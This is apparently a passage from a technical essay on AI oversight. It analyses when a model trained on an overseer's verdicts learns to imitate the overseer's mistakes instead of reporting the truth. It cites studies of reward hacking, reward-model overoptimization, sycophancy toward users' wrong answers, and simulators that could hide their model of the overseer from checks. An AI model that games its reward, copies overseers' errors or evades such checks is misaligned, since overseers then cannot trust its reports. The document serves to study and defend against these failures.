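These label counts are very uncertain. With 2,000 test questions, the 5.3% figure could easily be off by half a percentage point. If it were really 5.8%, a steady decline would reach 3% only after about 6.5 million labels. A curve that levels off at 3.1% would also fit the three points but never reach 3%.

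The error rate matters even more. If a developer checks 300 known answers and finds nine mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.4% to 5.6%. On the same trend, a predictor needs about 200 million labels to reach the lower figure and 76,000 to reach the upper one. With 3,000 known answers and 90 mistakes, the range narrows to roughly 800,000 to 9 million labels. Extra money may be better spent on known answers than on another tenfold increase in training labels.

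Pretraining on human text weakens this protection because it gives the predictor information beyond the overseer's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) expected future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, and warned that such models might simply imitate their human supervisors. If pretraining cuts the number of labels needed tenfold, the predictor in the example passes the 4.9% limit at about 16,000 labels instead of 160,000. If it cuts the number a hundredfold, 1,600 labels are enough, and the developer's 10,000 verdicts are more than the predictor needs. A tree whose workers are copies of the model in training probably helps the predictor even more.

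### Rare questions and answers found by search

A low average disagreement rate can hide a high rate on a small group of questions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test questions involve a rigged camera that the overseer can detect. The predictor disagrees with the overseer on 60 of these and on 230 of the other 9,900. Its overall disagreement rate is 2.9%, so training favours it even without a computation penalty, although it misses most of the rigged cameras. If rigged cameras later make up 30% of cases, its overall rate rises to nearly 20%.

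A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain only about ten rigged cameras. The developer therefore has to collect several hundred such cases, report the rate on them separately, and give them their true weight of 1% in the average. This works only for types of question the developer has thought of. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that a weak supervisor's confident mistakes do far more damage when the questions change, and can destabilise a model's training.

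When a system searches for the action or answer with the highest predicted verdict, it tends to find ones that the predictor overrates, even if these are otherwise rare. Most of the evidence for this comes from reward models, because they are learned predictors that developers routinely search against.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the overseer because they needed more verdicts than they could afford to collect from people. They trained smaller models on its verdicts, then optimized responses against those smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one the smaller model scored highest. As they optimized harder, the smaller model's score for the resulting responses kept rising, while the overseer's score rose and then fell.

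For the method that keeps the best of n responses, Gao and colleagues fitted the overseer's score with x(α − βx), where x measures how far the choice has moved from the model's usual responses and grows slowly with n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the score would peak at x = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses, and further search would lower it. They fitted the formula on up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

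With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. This is consistent with a defence that relies on scarce labels, although current pretrained models might need fewer labels than those of 2022 did.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the peak gain from search grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used for training. Their overseer had 70 billion parameters, and their predictors had between 0.6 and 4 billion and trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by only about 40%. For the smallest predictor, growth with the plain logarithm fitted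 almost equally well, but growth in proportion to the number of comparisons fitted far worse.

Their theory also implies that the number of responses a developer can safely choose among grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels. With 10,000 labels, a developer could therefore safely choose among about a thirtieth as many responses as with 300,000. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is an independent random draw, and the experiments tested at most 8,192 responses per prompt.

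Overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also described methods that train the language model directly on preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem persisting across training methods. In a legal-reasoning experiment, *Better Call Reward* (2026) used a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while the true reward stayed near zero.

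The test therefore needs another round, in which the developer searches for the answers that the predictor scores highest, runs the full overseer on them, and measures disagreement again. Adding the overseer's verdicts to the training data makes the predictor's task harder, as long as the overseer judges the answers correctly. If the same answers also fool the overseer, the new labels reward imitation.

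### Questions that cause inference mistakes

Christiano hoped that developers could build training data on which a step-by-step simulator makes inference mistakes and a truthful reporter doesn't. He noted that this would require a way to produce arbitrarily hard inference problems. The problems must also meet the conditions for protective questions, including that the overseer's verdict is correct.

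A learned predictor may fail on such questions too, but this affects training only if they are in the training data. Suppose a predictor disagrees with the overseer on 2% of ordinary questions and 40% of hard ones. If the developer uses the hard questions only for testing, the predictor's disagreement rate in training is 2%, and it does better than the truthful reporter. If hard questions make up 10% of the training data, the rate rises to 5.8%, above the 4.9% limit, and the truthful reporter does better.

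But the predictor can learn from hard questions once they are in its training data. The developer should measure how often the predictor disagrees with the overseer on these questions, first with a predictor that has never trained on them and then with one that has trained on, say, 1,000. If the disagreement rate drops from 40% to 5%, the second predictor's overall rate is only 2.3%, and the questions no longer protect the truthful reporter. Other types of hard question might still protect it, but each new type needs the same check.

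### Agreement on the overseer's mistakes

The disagreement rate doesn't show whether training has produced a truthful reporter or a simulator of the overseer. A reporter that disagrees with the overseer on 3% of questions might be correcting all of the overseer's mistakes, or copying them all and making others of its own. The difference shows up on the questions the overseer gets wrong. A truthful reporter should never agree with the verdict on these if the model knows the answer, while a perfect simulator always agrees.

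Suppose the overseer has error rate e, and a reporter copies a share a of the overseer's mistakes and disagrees with a share b of its correct verdicts. The reporter's total disagreement with the overseer is then e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b. Without a penalty, it beats the truthful reporter when (1 − e)b is less than ea. If the error rate is 3% and the reporter copies half the mistakes, b has to be below about 1.5%. A reporter that copies no mistakes can't beat the truthful reporter, even if it matches every correct verdict.

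Burns and colleagues applied this check to pairs of language models from the GPT-4 family, in which a small model supervised a larger one on questions with known answers. The larger model often agreed with its supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the larger model agrees with it on 80%, the larger model must share at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

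One of Burns and colleagues' tasks was predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, which resembles predicting an overseer's verdicts. On this task the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student reached when trained on correct labels. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and started falling well before it had seen every label once. They interpret this as overfitting to the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and recommends against training a strong model too long on weak supervision. Both results suggest that a small number of labels helps the truthful reporter.

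Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. This would favor the truthful reporter if it carried over to human overseers, but it may not. The students had not pretrained on text written by their supervisors, whereas language models pretrain on enormous amounts of human writing, which may make human mistakes much easier for them to copy.

The kind of mistake an overseer makes matters as well as the number. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but a student trained on one group has an error of 3 and a student trained on the other has an error of 6. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) argues that models are most likely to learn systematic errors, such as rewarding agreement with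 the user, because a simple rule reproduces many of them at once. An overseer with a 3% error rate is therefore in more danger if its mistakes follow a pattern.

The overseer and the student model trained on its verdicts may already share some mistakes before training, so imitation may not explain all of them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured this similarity for 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, to see whether it predicted how much the student would gain. A developer should record how often the base model makes the overseer's mistakes before it sees any verdicts, and attribute only the increase to training.

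The check also needs many known mistakes. At a 3% error rate, 300 known answers contain about nine mistakes, and a reporter that copies seven of them could have a true copying rate from about 40% to 97%. Collecting 100 mistakes takes more than 3,000 known answers. The developer could instead plant mistakes, for example by putting a false cost estimate in the file that the tree reads, but a reporter might treat planted mistakes differently from natural ones.

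### Looking for a description of the overseer

Another check examines the reporter's internal computation. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions to the vault problem. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. One family of entries started from the fact that a step-by-step simulator must contain some description of how the human thinks.

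The entries suggested several ways to find that description. A developer could train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalise the reporter if the predictions are accurate. The developer could also measure how little the reporter must change to become a good predictor of people. Either method has to predict something other than the reporter's ordinary answers, such as what people would say when they are unsure, because a truthful reporter also matches human answers on easy questions.

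The Alignment Research Center gave these entries honourable mentions rather than prizes because a simulator could contain the same description in scrambled form. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than reporting the truth, scrambling would add little complexity or computation, so a penalty might still favour the scrambled simulator. Recovering the description could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

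A learned predictor can pass the check without any scrambling. The rule that the tree prefers the cheaper design unless that design adds transfers doesn't include how the tree estimates costs or combines its leaves. A second model that searched the reporter for the tree's reasoning would find very little, even if the reporter matched 98% of the verdicts. Finding a detailed description of the overseer would be evidence of a simulator, but failing to find one wouldn't rule out a predictor. The check may also raise false alarms, since a large language model contains a lot of information about people whether or not its reporter uses it.

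A developer can also describe the overseer in the question and see whether changing the description changes the answer. The truth about the diamond doesn't depend on who is asking, so a truthful reporter should answer the same way each time. Harris and colleagues trained a model to check simple sums, with rewards that often favoured agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Each training question included a description of how suggestible the evaluator was. When they described a stricter evaluator than any in training, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. The effect appeared in only six of nine runs.

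Harris and colleagues propose describing an ideal evaluator once training is over, as a way to get better answers. A similar idea from the contest was to train on a series of increasingly careful overseers and hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might learn to simulate whichever overseer the description specifies. It could then behave badly when given a description that no overseer in the training data could have matched. Used as a check, the method would also miss any predictor that ignores the description.

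### How the test can mislead

Testing with a weak predictor makes an overseer look safer than it is. Suppose a better design halves the disagreement in the example at every label count. The new predictor reaches the 4.9% limit with about 3,200 labels instead of 160,000, and the 3% limit with about 51,000 instead of 2.6 million. The chess networks of 2024 and 2026 showed improvements of this size. A developer should repeat the test whenever a stronger base model becomes available, and shouldn't rely on a narrow margin.

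Leaked answers have the opposite effect and are a common weakness in tests of how well language models predict people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared the models' predictions with human responses on new scenarios. As with the court forecasts, the safest test questions are newer than the model's training data.

Easy questions can make any reporter look like a good imitator. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examined language models that try to predict another model's answers, with or without explanations of how that model works. On a set of film reviews, the predictions matched the correct label nearly 100% of the time whatever the prompt contained, which suggests that the models were solving the task themselves. Telling them to simulate the other model didn't improve agreement. If 80% of a developer's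 questions are easy enough for everyone to get right, a 3% overall disagreement rate means 15% on the rest. The average is the right figure for the criterion if training has the same mix, but it is weak evidence that the predictor has learned how the overseer judges.

A biased set of known answers distorts the estimated limit. Questions that people can check are usually easier than the ones that made the developer want an expensive overseer. Suppose the tree is wrong on 3% of questions with checkable answers and 10% of the others, and the others make up 80% of the training data. Its true error rate is 8.6%, and without any computation penalty, the predictor needs only about 6,600 labels to beat the truthful reporter. A developer who used the 3% figure would think it needed 2.6 million. Keeping the tree's verdicts on new transit designs and checking them years later would reduce this bias,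 but only for designs that get built.
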